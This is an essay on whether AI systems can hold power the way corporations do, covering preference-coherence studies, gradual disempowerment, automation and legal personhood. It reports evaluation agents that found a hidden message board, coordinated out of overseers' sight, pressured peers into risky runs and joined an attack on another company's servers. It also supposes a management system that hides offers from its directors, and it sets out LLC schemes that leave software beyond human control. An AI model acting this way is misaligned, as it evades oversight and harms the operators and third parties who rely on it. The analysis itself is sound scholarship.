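A coding agent has to keep track of which files exist and which tests have failed, so it seems to have something like beliefs. A critic might say that it only produces text that fits the text before it, since a language model may answer the same question differently when a user rewords it. Christian List replies with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps it to predict. Whether a particular system has done so is largely an empirical question. List also cites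 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models contain representations of place and time, and that these representations held up across different prompts.

The agent also behaves as if it had a goal. When one repair fails, it tries another, which a program working through a fixed list would not do. The goal came from the shop, but List's definition doesn't restrict where goals come from, and employees get many of theirs from their managers. It is harder to tell which goal the agent has. An agent that aims at a working website and one that aims at passing the tests will behave the same way until one of them finds a way to pass the tests without repairing the website.

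The last condition is that the agent can act on these states. The website agent meets this condition because it can change the code. List's later paper adds a check on whether an agent's goal causes its action. The goal causes the action if the agent wouldn't have acted without the goal, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. We could test the website agent by asking it only to describe the fault, in which case it should leave the code alone. We could also rearrange the code and see whether the agent still makes the repair.

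The agent did nothing until the shop asked. Some philosophers regard this as a reason to see it as a partner in human action rather than as acting on its own. List answers that an agent can be dormant part of the time, like a hibernating animal, and that some systems could work on a long task, such as watching a coastline, without waiting for instructions.

An agent of this kind plausibly meets List's conditions while it is working. But companies also have aims that last from one decision to the next. For example, we can predict that U.S. Steel will try to avoid losses next year as well as this year. To know whether AI systems also have lasting aims, we need evidence about whether their preferences stay the same over time.

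### Do language models have stable preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome. Then they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so that no ranking fits its choices.

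Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because three choices can come out in eight ways and two of those are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether one set of values could account for a model's choices. They assumed that the value a model places on an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ*x*, with a spread of σ*x*. The chance that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

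P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If a parrot has an average value of 1, a mug has an average of 0, and both have a variance σ² of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The better such a formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same approach on seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted values correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back.

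Even when a test presents the options in both orders, a model that always picks the first one will choose each option half the time, and will look indifferent when it has no view at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options, counts an answer that changes with the order as a response to surface form rather than a preference.

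A model can also avoid cycles without having a single ranking. Suppose it picks a kayak over a parrot 80 per cent of the time, and a parrot over a mug 70 per cent of the time. If its choices came from one ranking with some random noise, we would normally expect it to pick the kayak over the mug at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, there is no cycle, but something other than noise is affecting its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports statistically significant violations of this kind in every combination of model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for the order and labelling of the options. (The test assumes the same kind of noise for every outcome, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.)

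The title of that paper suggests an explanation familiar from the theory of groups. A model might answer each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random: kayak, parrot, mug; parrot, mug, kayak; or mug, kayak, parrot. It would then prefer the kayak to the parrot two times in three, the parrot to the mug two times in three, and the mug to the kayak two times in three. Each ranking is coherent, but together they produce a cycle, as the votes of a three-person committee can. The model would have the same trouble as the committee in forming a single point of view, and it would not have the committee's chance to resolve the conflict through discussion.

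Models also look more coherent on some subjects than on others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), 95.7 to 100 per cent of the choices checked for cycles were consistent, depending on the model. The models did worst on the requirement that adding an irrelevant option shouldn't affect the choice between the others. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted one ranking of moral principles, but it applied a ranking decisively (making nearly the same choice at least nine times in ten) in only eight. No model's choices fitted a ranking in all 12 sets, though GPT-5.2's did in ten.

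### From answers to actions

An agent's preferences are supposed to guide what it does, but most of these experiments only record what models say they would choose. Economists distinguish such stated preferences from revealed preferences, which people show by choosing when something is at stake. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) predicts a gap between the two in language models, partly because they learn from text written by people, whose words and choices often differ.

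Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a shorter or a longer version of a job, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two pieces of professional work to begin. (The researchers stopped the professional work early to save money, but the models didn't know that they would.)

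Models were more likely to choose the short version when a task was tedious, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. Wang and colleagues also mention a study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences, so this isn't settled.

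Making a person do the job she chooses gives her a reason to choose honestly, because a dull job takes her time and effort. We don't know whether a model loses anything by doing a dull job. This weakens the comparison with human workers, but not Wang and colleagues' finding that models have preferences, which they define as dispositions to choose. Nearly all the models preferred "leisure" questions to any other kind, but the researchers had built those questions from what models write when they can write anything. The models may just be choosing the text they were already most likely to produce.

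Other results suggest that a model's preferences may not carry over from one setting to another. The models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* had very predictable preferences, but these failed to work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from questionnaires did not directly carry over to strategic games, in which a model has to weigh several aims at once. If a company consistently acted on different priorities from the ones it described to its shareholders, we would judge its goals by what it did. But if it acted differently in every setting, we might start to doubt that it had any goals.

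List and Pettit hold group agents to a different standard. If the company in their example accepts all three premises, it has to accept that it should buy the guard, but it doesn't have to rank 500 outcomes. Tests of preference reveal little about this sort of coherence, because a model could rank kayaks and parrots with perfect consistency and still contradict itself about whether a website is working.

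Nobody has tested U.S. Steel with thousands of paired choices, and its sales and finance departments might well have given different answers. It would be unfair to demand more consistency of a language model than of a company. Companies usually have some way of dealing with contradictions once they start to cause trouble, such as a board that can overrule one department. The most relevant evidence about AI agents would therefore come from watching whether they notice and correct their own contradictions during long tasks.

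### Does an agent have to keep itself going?

Enactivists would not accept even perfectly coherent preferences as enough for agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) object that a language model, unlike a living thing, is not produced by its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

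This objection separates AI systems from companies more sharply than most. A company does keep itself going to some extent. It sells things, uses the money to pay its staff, and replaces those who leave. If it does this badly for long enough, it goes bankrupt. Nothing comparable happens to a language model that gives a bad answer, although its developer may eventually withdraw it. Someone could therefore accept that U.S. Steel was an agent and deny that the website agent is one. (An enactivist might well reject companies too, since their employees do the maintaining.)

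Developers of AI agents could narrow this difference. An agent that writes notes for later use is affected by its earlier actions, and one that had to earn money for its own computing would need to succeed to keep running, much as a company does. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably ask whether such an agent cared about continuing or was only following instructions to continue.

It is also unclear why a system's power should depend on whether it maintains itself. If an AI system controlled a dam and nobody could stop it from opening the gates, people downstream would be in the same danger whether or not it maintained itself. The enactivists could answer that a system that didn't maintain itself would be dangerous like a flood, without having power over anyone. That answer is less convincing if the system opens the gates when people refuse to do what it asks.

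### Which part of an AI system would hold the power?

A company is a fairly definite thing, with a register of directors and a bank account. It is less obvious what an AI system is. Suppose a hospital chain uses a thousand copies of one model to buy supplies, and each copy is allowed to spend up to £10,000.

| Possible holder | What it has | Why it might not be the holder |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Tendencies that all the copies share, such as favouring famous brands | It does nothing until somebody runs it |
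| One running copy | A task, a record of its work so far and £10,000 | A supplier it rejects can try another copy |
| The deployed product | Instructions, software tools and a list of approved suppliers | The hospitals can change all of these |
| The thousand copies together | Up to £10 million to spend | They have no way of deciding anything together |

List holds that the agent is the system as a whole rather than the computer it runs on, much as a person, rather than her brain, makes choices. This rules out the computer as the agent but none of these four candidates.

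Suppose many hospitals buy supplies through copies of one AI model, and a small manufacturer of surgical gloves goes out of business because every copy prefers a famous brand. No copy set out to ruin it, and none could have done so alone. The trained model explains what happened better than anything about a particular copy. But a thousand human buyers from the same business school might also share a taste for famous brands, and we wouldn't say that the school had power over the glove maker unless it could still tell them what to buy. The model's developer may have that kind of power, because it can retrain the model. The hospitals could also tell the copies to consider smaller suppliers.

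The experiments on preferences are mostly about the trained model, because researchers combine answers from many separate runs. A copy that is buying gloves has instructions and a budget, and may act differently. For a short task, the running copy together with its tools fits List's conditions best, since it has the information, has the goal and does the buying. If it keeps its notes and continues for months, the agent might be the continuing deployment, even if the hospitals replace the model, just as a company can survive a change of staff.

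However, replacing the model might not change the buying much. Wang and colleagues tested models from ten providers and found that they ranked types of question similarly, with a typical correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed less about professional tasks. If models from different companies tend to make similar choices, glove makers could face much the same obstacle at every hospital, even though no single AI system would be responsible for it.

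### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The thousand buyers never communicate. Agents that do could perhaps form a group agent, and in 2026 some came closer to this than anyone had intended. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone found a service they could use as a shared message board. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, published an investigation of what followed. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) recounts their findings and asks what sort of thing the agents had created.

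About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents developed ways to identify themselves, claim shared resources and avoid getting in each other's way, and they used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP as signals. One agent that helped set up the main board passed a dossier of its work to a successor. The successor became an important coordinator and gave tasks to many others. But it tried to delegate, other coordinators appeared, and it was not the main coordinator of the attack.

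Some agents tried to recruit others for experiments that risked ending the recruit's run. They looked for agents that had little of their budget left. One agent agreed, wrote in its reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay. Another agent reminded it of its commitment, and it resolved to go ahead. Grinbaum warns that such written reasoning may not reveal what caused an agent's behaviour. He also notes that the investigators used AI systems for much of the analysis because they had so much material, and that some of these systems were too sympathetic to the agents.

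Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which only stores messages, from what he calls the Board, the social order that arose from using it. Nobody designed the Board, and it outlasted particular agents. It had different roles, and agents treated its rules as reasons to act, though some disobeyed. He describes this as a loop because agents produced the rules through their messages and later agents found them already in place.

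He concludes that the Board was less than a corporate agent but more than a statistical aggregate. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were unclear, and it had no unified decision procedure. The missing procedure is probably the most serious gap under List's conditions. The board's files might have served as shared beliefs, but it is hard to say what the Board wanted when coordinators were pursuing different projects and nothing settled which of them spoke for it. The Board seems closer to the Youngstown steelworkers' occupation than to their union local, although its conventions and handovers gave it some of a union's continuity.

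Grinbaum argues that to explain what one agent did, we need to know what other agents had asked of it and what conventions they had established, as well as its original task. That is a good reason to study the agents together, but it doesn't require us to treat the group as an agent in its own right. We can explain what the reluctant recruit did by its promise and by the agent that reminded it. This also suggests that power within the group lay partly with particular agents, such as the recruiters, who could get others to do what those others might not otherwise have done.

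Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels become a group with a common undertaking by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. He found no such oath in the investigators' account, only many small acts such as answering a request or copying a convention. Yet within days, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". He thinks people can hardly understand 70,000 messages without turning them into a story with a main character. Such a story may be useful, but it is not evidence that the group it describes could make decisions.

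If a later group of agents adopted a voting rule, kept to its decisions and could speak through a representative, it would have a much stronger claim to be a group agent. It would also be an odd precedent, because even if a group is nothing more than its members, as people have long worried, these members would be software rather than people.

### Agents that nobody needs

Showing that an AI system is clearly an agent would not settle who has power. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents separately on autonomy (how far they can act without outside direction), efficacy (roughly how much they can affect their surroundings), the complexity of their goals, and the generality of their abilities. An agent could therefore be highly autonomous and have almost no effect on its surroundings.

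Wang and colleagues told models that they had some free time and could do whatever they liked, gave them a fresh computing environment with web search, and limited each session to ten turns. These agents may have had goals and chosen between ways of pursuing them, but they had no money to spend and no authority to sign anything, and nobody was waiting for their work.

If the hospitals used the same model to decide which suppliers to pay, it could have considerable power without its preferences being any more coherent. The suppliers would need its approval, the bank would honour its payments, and the hospitals' staff would treat its orders as valid. As with the agency that relied on a model to decide benefit claims, whether that power was the model's own would depend on whether it was pursuing its own goals and how easily people could correct or replace it.

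## What difference does it make that organizations are made of people?

In 1979, U.S. Steel couldn't have ordered pencils unless somebody filled in the form. If every employee of a hospital chain stayed home tomorrow, its AI buying agents could still order surgical gloves, though nobody would be there to unpack them. List explains this difference by saying that people constitute a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does.

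Organizations depend on people in two ways. Founders cause a company to exist, as a bricklayer causes a house to exist, and the company may outlive them by a century. Its present members constitute it, as bricks constitute a house that can't stand without them, so what the company does today depends on what they do today. An AI system's designers all cause it to exist, as founders do, but they don't constitute it.

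Some cases are less clear. A remote pilot is arguably part of the system that flies a drone, and List sets such hybrids aside. If a chatbot passes its hardest questions to a call centre, the people there are part of the service. At the other extreme, List thinks some AI systems could evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer.

### A clearer case but a weaker precedent

An AI system could be a clearer example of nonhuman power than any company, because it has no members an individualist could credit with its power. Whether anyone controls it from outside depends on who can retrain it, switch it off or cut off its money, and in some future case nobody might be able to do so.

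List describes three roles through which people can share responsibility for what a company or an AI system does. They may carry out its actions, authorize them, or design the company or system itself. A company always needs people to carry out its actions, whereas an AI system may have only owners and designers, and the designers may have moved on to other jobs.

Companies are a weaker precedent for nonhuman power because they are made of people. Every company and state so far has exercised its power through people. Companies usually obey court orders, others can bargain with them, and their worst secrets often come out, but we don't know how much of this is due to the people inside them. If much of it is, the same may not be true of a nonhuman power that doesn't rely on people.

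### When members refuse

Members can check an organization by refusing orders, striking, leaking documents or resigning. The organization also has to pay them, and it needs at least their grudging consent because it can't watch everyone all day. Even if Coleman was right that people lose power to organizations, members can still obstruct them.

In March 1920 a brigade of German soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Its Social Democratic ministers and the trade unions called a general strike, which soon left the capital without trams or electricity. Senior civil servants wouldn't work for Kapp, and the central bank refused to give him money without an authorized signature. He held the government buildings but couldn't govern, and he gave up after four days.

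Refusal had also helped the coup start, because nearly all the generals declined when the government asked them to stop the brigade. Human members don't reliably use their power to obstruct for good ends, but that power makes it hard for a few people to run a state when almost everyone else in it has stopped obeying them.

Britain's infected blood scandal shows how the same check can fail. The National Health Service (NHS) gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products in the 1970s and 1980s, although the risk of infection was significant and known. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* attributes the scandal to the action and inaction of doctors, managers, politicians and others. Some people did object. In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the centre that monitored infectious diseases in England and Wales, urged the Department of Health to withdraw products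 made from recent American donations until the risk of AIDS was clearer. That July the government's expert advisers decided against withdrawal, partly because they feared a shortage, and doctors went on prescribing the products.

Galbraith could warn the department, but he had nothing it needed that he could withhold. A Berlin tram driver had less influence on an ordinary day, but he could see the soldiers and expect other drivers to stop work too. In the NHS, each person contributed a little to the harm, and many understood only part of it. A doctor who refused to prescribe would also have had to find another treatment for a patient who might bleed to death.

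The check is also weaker because employees need their wages. An employer depends on its staff as a whole, but each employee usually depends on the employer much more than the employer depends on her. A person with a mortgage may obey an order that she would refuse if she could afford to resign. Strikes partly solve this problem, because replacing all the clerks is harder than replacing one.

### States and economies that don't need people

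Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that AI could remove this sort of check from whole societies. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human labour and thought.
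3. If AI systems replace that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. AI systems may also respond more effectively to incentives that already reward harming people.
5. A loss of influence in one system will spread to the others.
6. So people could permanently lose any real influence over their future.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending, which people fund largely from their wages, is about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments have also needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gave them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. A government can't treat its soldiers' families too badly if it wants the soldiers to defend it.

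Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes, 80 from workers and 20 from company profits. If half the workers withheld their taxes for a year, the government would lose 40. After companies automate most jobs, it still collects 100, but 10 comes from workers and 90 from profits, so the same protest would cost it only 5. A company that earned half of all profits could withhold 10 before automation and 45 afterwards. Structural power has shifted from the workers to the company.

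The AI systems in this example don't need to have goals. If people own the company and control its systems, power has moved from many people to a few. Kulveit and colleagues also consider an outcome in which people hand over so many decisions that AI systems come to hold much of the power themselves. We would need separate evidence for that, of the kind List's conditions require.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies automate because their competitors do, and governments automate because they fear falling behind their rivals. Their argument doesn't assume that AI systems plot to seize power, or even that they fail to follow instructions. Perhaps their most original point is that a loss in one area can spread to another. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This protects people's living standards, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs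 their taxes, so they lose one way to influence it.

The process might look harmless for a long time to someone who watched only wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do every task.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), replying directly to Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they consider only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it. When people feel threatened, they strike, organize and vote for new parties, and this has reversed many trends in history.

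Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who expected AI to take their jobs in ten years might start a political conflict now. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity". He thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

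Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. That would make resistance difficult, but Jedlička seems right that they don't examine how actual conflicts might go. The strikers in Berlin won because Kapp needed trams, electricity and money. Jedlička's objection is strong if people resist while governments and companies still need them, but people who wait until their work hardly matters may have much less to bargain with.

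Expectations can also weaken people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a student who expects software to do accounting won't train as an accountant, and a firm that expects the same won't train her either. Human accountants could then become scarce before the software was good enough to replace them, which would give companies another reason to use it.

Jedlička borrows a historian's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to go through. Refusing a technology is easier for a country than for a firm. A firm that refuses may lose its customers to one that adopts the technology, whereas a government can forbid all its firms to adopt it, though it might still worry about firms in other countries.

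The history behind the argument is also open to question. The cotton planters of the American South depended almost entirely on enslaved workers but didn't serve those workers' interests. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. Conversely, many governments pay generous pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments respect elections because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would cause trouble otherwise, so voting also relies on people being needed. That is plausible but hard to test while every state still needs people.

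Schools are an awkward example too. Kulveit and colleagues claim that states educated people because they depended on them, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan among their sources. Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that central governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after episodes of mass violence in order to teach obedience. On her account, those governments did depend on their people, but only to stay peaceful.

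Oil states may be the closest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Scholars dispute how much of this is due to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil generally didn't make them less democratic. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that since about 1980, oil has made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country with strong institutions might similarly remain democratic if most work were automated, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army.

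The change might also stop partway. *Competing With Smart Machines* (2025) belongs to a line of organizational research arguing that partial automation is more likely than mass unemployment. People would then keep some power to refuse, and how much would depend on which jobs they kept.

### A landlord that automates in stages

Suppose a company lets 20,000 flats and employs 40 housing officers. About 2,000 tenants a year fall behind with their rent, and for each one an officer decides whether to offer a payment plan or start an eviction.

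The company first buys an AI system that advises its officers, who follow the advice in 95 per cent of cases. That figure isn't enough to establish who is deciding, because the officers may follow the advice only after checking it. The company could find out by inserting 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If the officers reject 90 of them, they are still deciding the cases, but if they reject only five, they are just passing on the system's recommendations. Even then, the power over tenants belongs to the company as long as it chose the system's goals and can change them.

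Next, the company lets the system make the routine decisions and keeps five officers to hear appeals. An officer might have refused to evict a family just before Christmas, or told a newspaper about a cruel policy. Suppose each officer has a 5 per cent chance of leaking such a policy, independently of the others. With 40 officers, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 87 per cent. With five, it is about 23 per cent. (In practice, one officer's leak may encourage or frighten the rest.)

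At this stage the directors have gained power, and the AI system may have none of its own. Their orders now take effect exactly as they give them, a degree of control Frederick the Great never had. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to appeal to governments, because AI officials that someone can control don't build up their own power bases or object to orders out of conviction.

If models replaced eviction officers, a developer could still train them to refuse unlawful evictions. But forty officers will probably disagree about a bad order, and some may resist it, whereas copies of one model will tend to all accept it or all refuse it. Whoever can retrain the model can also change every copy at once.

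People can lose direct control of a system without the system gaining power. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. The staff couldn't stop the trading during that time, but the software wasn't pursuing any goal, so it hadn't taken charge of the firm.

Finally, the landlord automates management. The system sets rents, hires contractors, gives the remaining dozen people their tasks, and writes the reports that the directors read. If the directors can check the records themselves and replace the system over a weekend, the company still holds the power. Suppose instead that the system aims to keep every flat occupied and leaves a good offer to buy some of the buildings out of its reports, and that no person knows how the business works. The system would then have power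 over the company, much as Weber's officials had power over their ministers.

A possibility between these two is that the system is part of the company, rather than its tool or its master. A 2025 workshop, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, considered whether AI systems could be members of group agents. If they can, software is now part of the landlord, whose decisions depend on the system's judgments as well as those of its directors and staff. The company could then hold the power over tenants even though software makes most of the decisions.

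The philosopher Kendy Hess, who gave a keynote at that workshop on organizational structure as an AI technology, had earlier argued in *The Free Will of Corporations* (2014) that a corporation isn't a puppet if it acts from its own commitments and responds to reasons. On that view, the landlord could keep the same commitments while software replaced most of its staff, just as it could while one generation of staff replaced another. The case would be harder for an individualist, who thinks a company's power is really its members' power. If some of those members are software, then some of that power belongs to the software.

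The landlord's dozen remaining people may not have any power over the system as a group. Storrs-Fox argues that the left-handed employees of a company aren't a group agent, because they have no goals or actions of their own apart from the company's. They wouldn't become one if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues. The landlord's people might likewise get their tasks from the system and hardly know each other. Each of them could refuse a task, but they couldn't decide anything together unless they organized, for example by forming a union.

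Storrs-Fox also thinks that a mixed group understands right and wrong through its human members, and that it can apply this understanding to a particular action only if people play an appropriate part in bringing that action about. For example, if the dozen all repair boilers, they can't stop an unfair eviction that they never hear about.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that groups of AI agents divide up work, follow routines and produce results together. It attributes this to mechanisms such as shared memory and protocols, rather than to the motivation, identity and trust that hold human organizations together. A housing officer may object to an eviction because her sister rents one of the flats, which is a reason no protocol would supply.

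Few companies seem to be near the last stage. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey were removing layers of middle management and using AI agents for routine work, and that one healthcare company had replaced ten software engineers with three people overseeing agents. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, most organizations were still at an early stage of such changes, and that the largest changes were at companies with advanced digital systems.

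How much these cuts shift power depends on what the managers did. An analyst told Fortune that much of management had become "workflow babysitting". Replacing a manager with software changes little about who can stop a plan if she only passed on instructions and collected reports. It changes much more if she sometimes told the directors that a plan was illegal, even though both managers might have the same position on the organization chart.

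A company run entirely by software would still depend on people outside it. In October 2008 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, stopped carrying out evictions from foreclosed homes because his deputies kept finding tenants who had paid their rent and knew nothing about the foreclosure. He resumed evictions later that month, with new safeguards for tenants. The banks had the legal right to the buildings, but they had to wait for the sheriff.

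## Could an AI system gain legal powers the way corporations did?

The banks in Cook County could call on a sheriff only because the law lets a bank own a building and go to court over it. An AI system has no such legal rights. The landlord's software might set the rents and choose whom to evict, but the flats, the leases and the money belong to the company.

### What legal personhood would add

Suppose Anna owns 50 vending machines and lets an AI agent run them. The agent chooses the snacks, sets the prices and pays a contractor to fill the machines. After two years, the business has $80,000 in the bank. The money belongs to Anna, so she can spend it on herself and her creditors can seize it. If she dies, her heirs can sell the machines and delete the agent.

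If the agent were a legal person that could own property, make contracts and sue, it could own the $80,000 from Anna, take the contractor to court, and carry on after her death. Owning the money would probably matter most, because an agent that could pay for its own computing and hire people would no longer need Anna's goodwill. It would still need banks and courts to respect its claims.

Personhood would make less difference to everyday contracts, because software already makes many of them. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that the law treats the software as an extension of whoever uses it, so the contracts bind the user. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, as an employee is when she buys supplies for her employer, so AI agents do not yet qualify.

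Roman slaves were in a similar position. A slave had no legal personality, but his master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for him to run a business with. Some slaves handled large sums this way. But the master still owned the fund and could take it back, as Anna can.

### Legal agents and moral agents

Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency, which addresses the objection that an AI vending machine operator can't be a legal person because it doesn't understand right and wrong. He classifies agents by whether their agency is legal or moral, whether they are individuals or collectives, and whether they are human. He then sorts the eight resulting types by how widely people accept them.

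| Kind of agent | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
| Human collective, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| Non-human collective, such as a corporation | Conventional | Contested |
| Individual non-human, such as an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

The corporation is the useful precedent in the table because courts have held companies to contracts for centuries while philosophers disagreed about whether a company can be morally at fault. A legislature could likewise let Anna's AI agent own vending machines without first settling whether it is a moral agent. The table doesn't show that the legislature should do this, and Fourie puts an AI system in a different row from the corporation because it isn't a collective.

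### A limited status for AI

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum explored legal personhood for AI in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), long before any AI system could have used it. He imagined a trust, in which a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit. At first, a human trustee takes investment advice from a program. Later, the program makes nearly all the decisions and the human just signs the papers. Finally, someone setting up a new trust names the program as trustee because it is cheaper than a human and won't steal.

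Solum considered the objection that a program serving as trustee couldn't compensate anyone for its mistakes, and answered that it could carry insurance. He also asked how the program would handle events the trust's terms didn't cover. A human could make those decisions, but then the human might be the real trustee.

Later proposals mostly borrow from company law. Some scholars would register companies owned by people and run by AI systems, partly so that courts could tell which of millions of AI agents they were dealing with. Others would give an AI system a company with a fixed purpose, under a holding company that people control and can use to undo the arrangement. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". Nothing came of this, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

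Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make an AI system a person, but that none has to and none should at present. He distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting personhood, which appeal to its usefulness, from inherent reasons, which appeal to what the entity deserves. Companies got their status for instrumental reasons. People who think an AI system might deserve it have a less encouraging precedent in the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, on whose behalf lawyers went to court in New York. The judges refused to treat them as persons because they couldn't bear duties. (Critics replied that babies can't either.)

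He rejects the comparison with companies partly because an AI system's decisions are harder to trace to human beings. Making the system a legal person could also help its makers avoid blame. And personhood isn't necessary, because software can already trade on somebody's behalf. One of several options he lists for the future would let AI systems act for people in limited areas such as logistics, but never in their own name.

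These are reasons for a legislature to refuse personhood to an AI system, but they don't show that personhood would give the system no power. The point about tracing decisions may even be a reason to call the system powerful, since a decision that nobody can trace to a human being is harder to attribute to one. Chesterman also accepts that AI systems could operate through companies if necessary, provided that the usual rules on liability applied. A company might give an AI system most of what personhood would.

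### A company with nobody in it

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that existing American law already allows this. His idea uses the limited liability company, or LLC, which has fewer rules than an ordinary corporation. Its owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, determines how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps, which Anna could follow:

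1. She forms an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the AI system decides.
3. She transfers the vending machines and the software to the LLC.
4. She resigns, which leaves the LLC without any members.

The company now owns the software that runs it. Bayern accepts in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that such software is not a legal person. But it can use the company's legal powers, and no human inside the company can overrule it. The software needn't be clever, but it would have to be able to hire a lawyer, because anyone who sued the company would win by default if nobody appeared to defend it.

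Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the same statute describes circumstances in which an LLC can go on without members, so the definition can't rule out memberless LLCs. Scherer thinks those provisions cover only short gaps, such as the time it takes to replace a member who has died. That reading seems natural, though Virginia's statute sets no default time limit.

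Anna could avoid the dispute by forming two companies, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company would then have the other as its only member, which meets the legal requirement to have a member without involving a human.

She could also fill the company with members who can't overrule the software. In one of Bayern's examples, a thousand strangers each accept a small payment to become members. Any change needs 990 votes, but 20 members have agreed in advance always to vote no, so at most 980 can vote yes. By Coleman's measure, the members' power to act is zero, so an individualist could not credit the company's power to any of them.

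This doesn't mean that the software has the power instead. If it only reorders crisps when a machine runs low and raises prices with inflation, it is carrying out Anna's instructions after she has gone, just as a will can restrict how an estate is used after its owner dies. The case for saying that the software has power is stronger if it makes its own plans and changes them when they fail.

### LoPucki's warning

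In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that an LLC can exist without members but accepts that the pair of companies would work, and the prospect alarms him. His concern is with companies run by software that makes decisions without human participation and that nobody can modify any longer. He says these companies could use legal rights, including the rights to privacy, to protection from unreasonable searches, and to spend money on political campaigns. They could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

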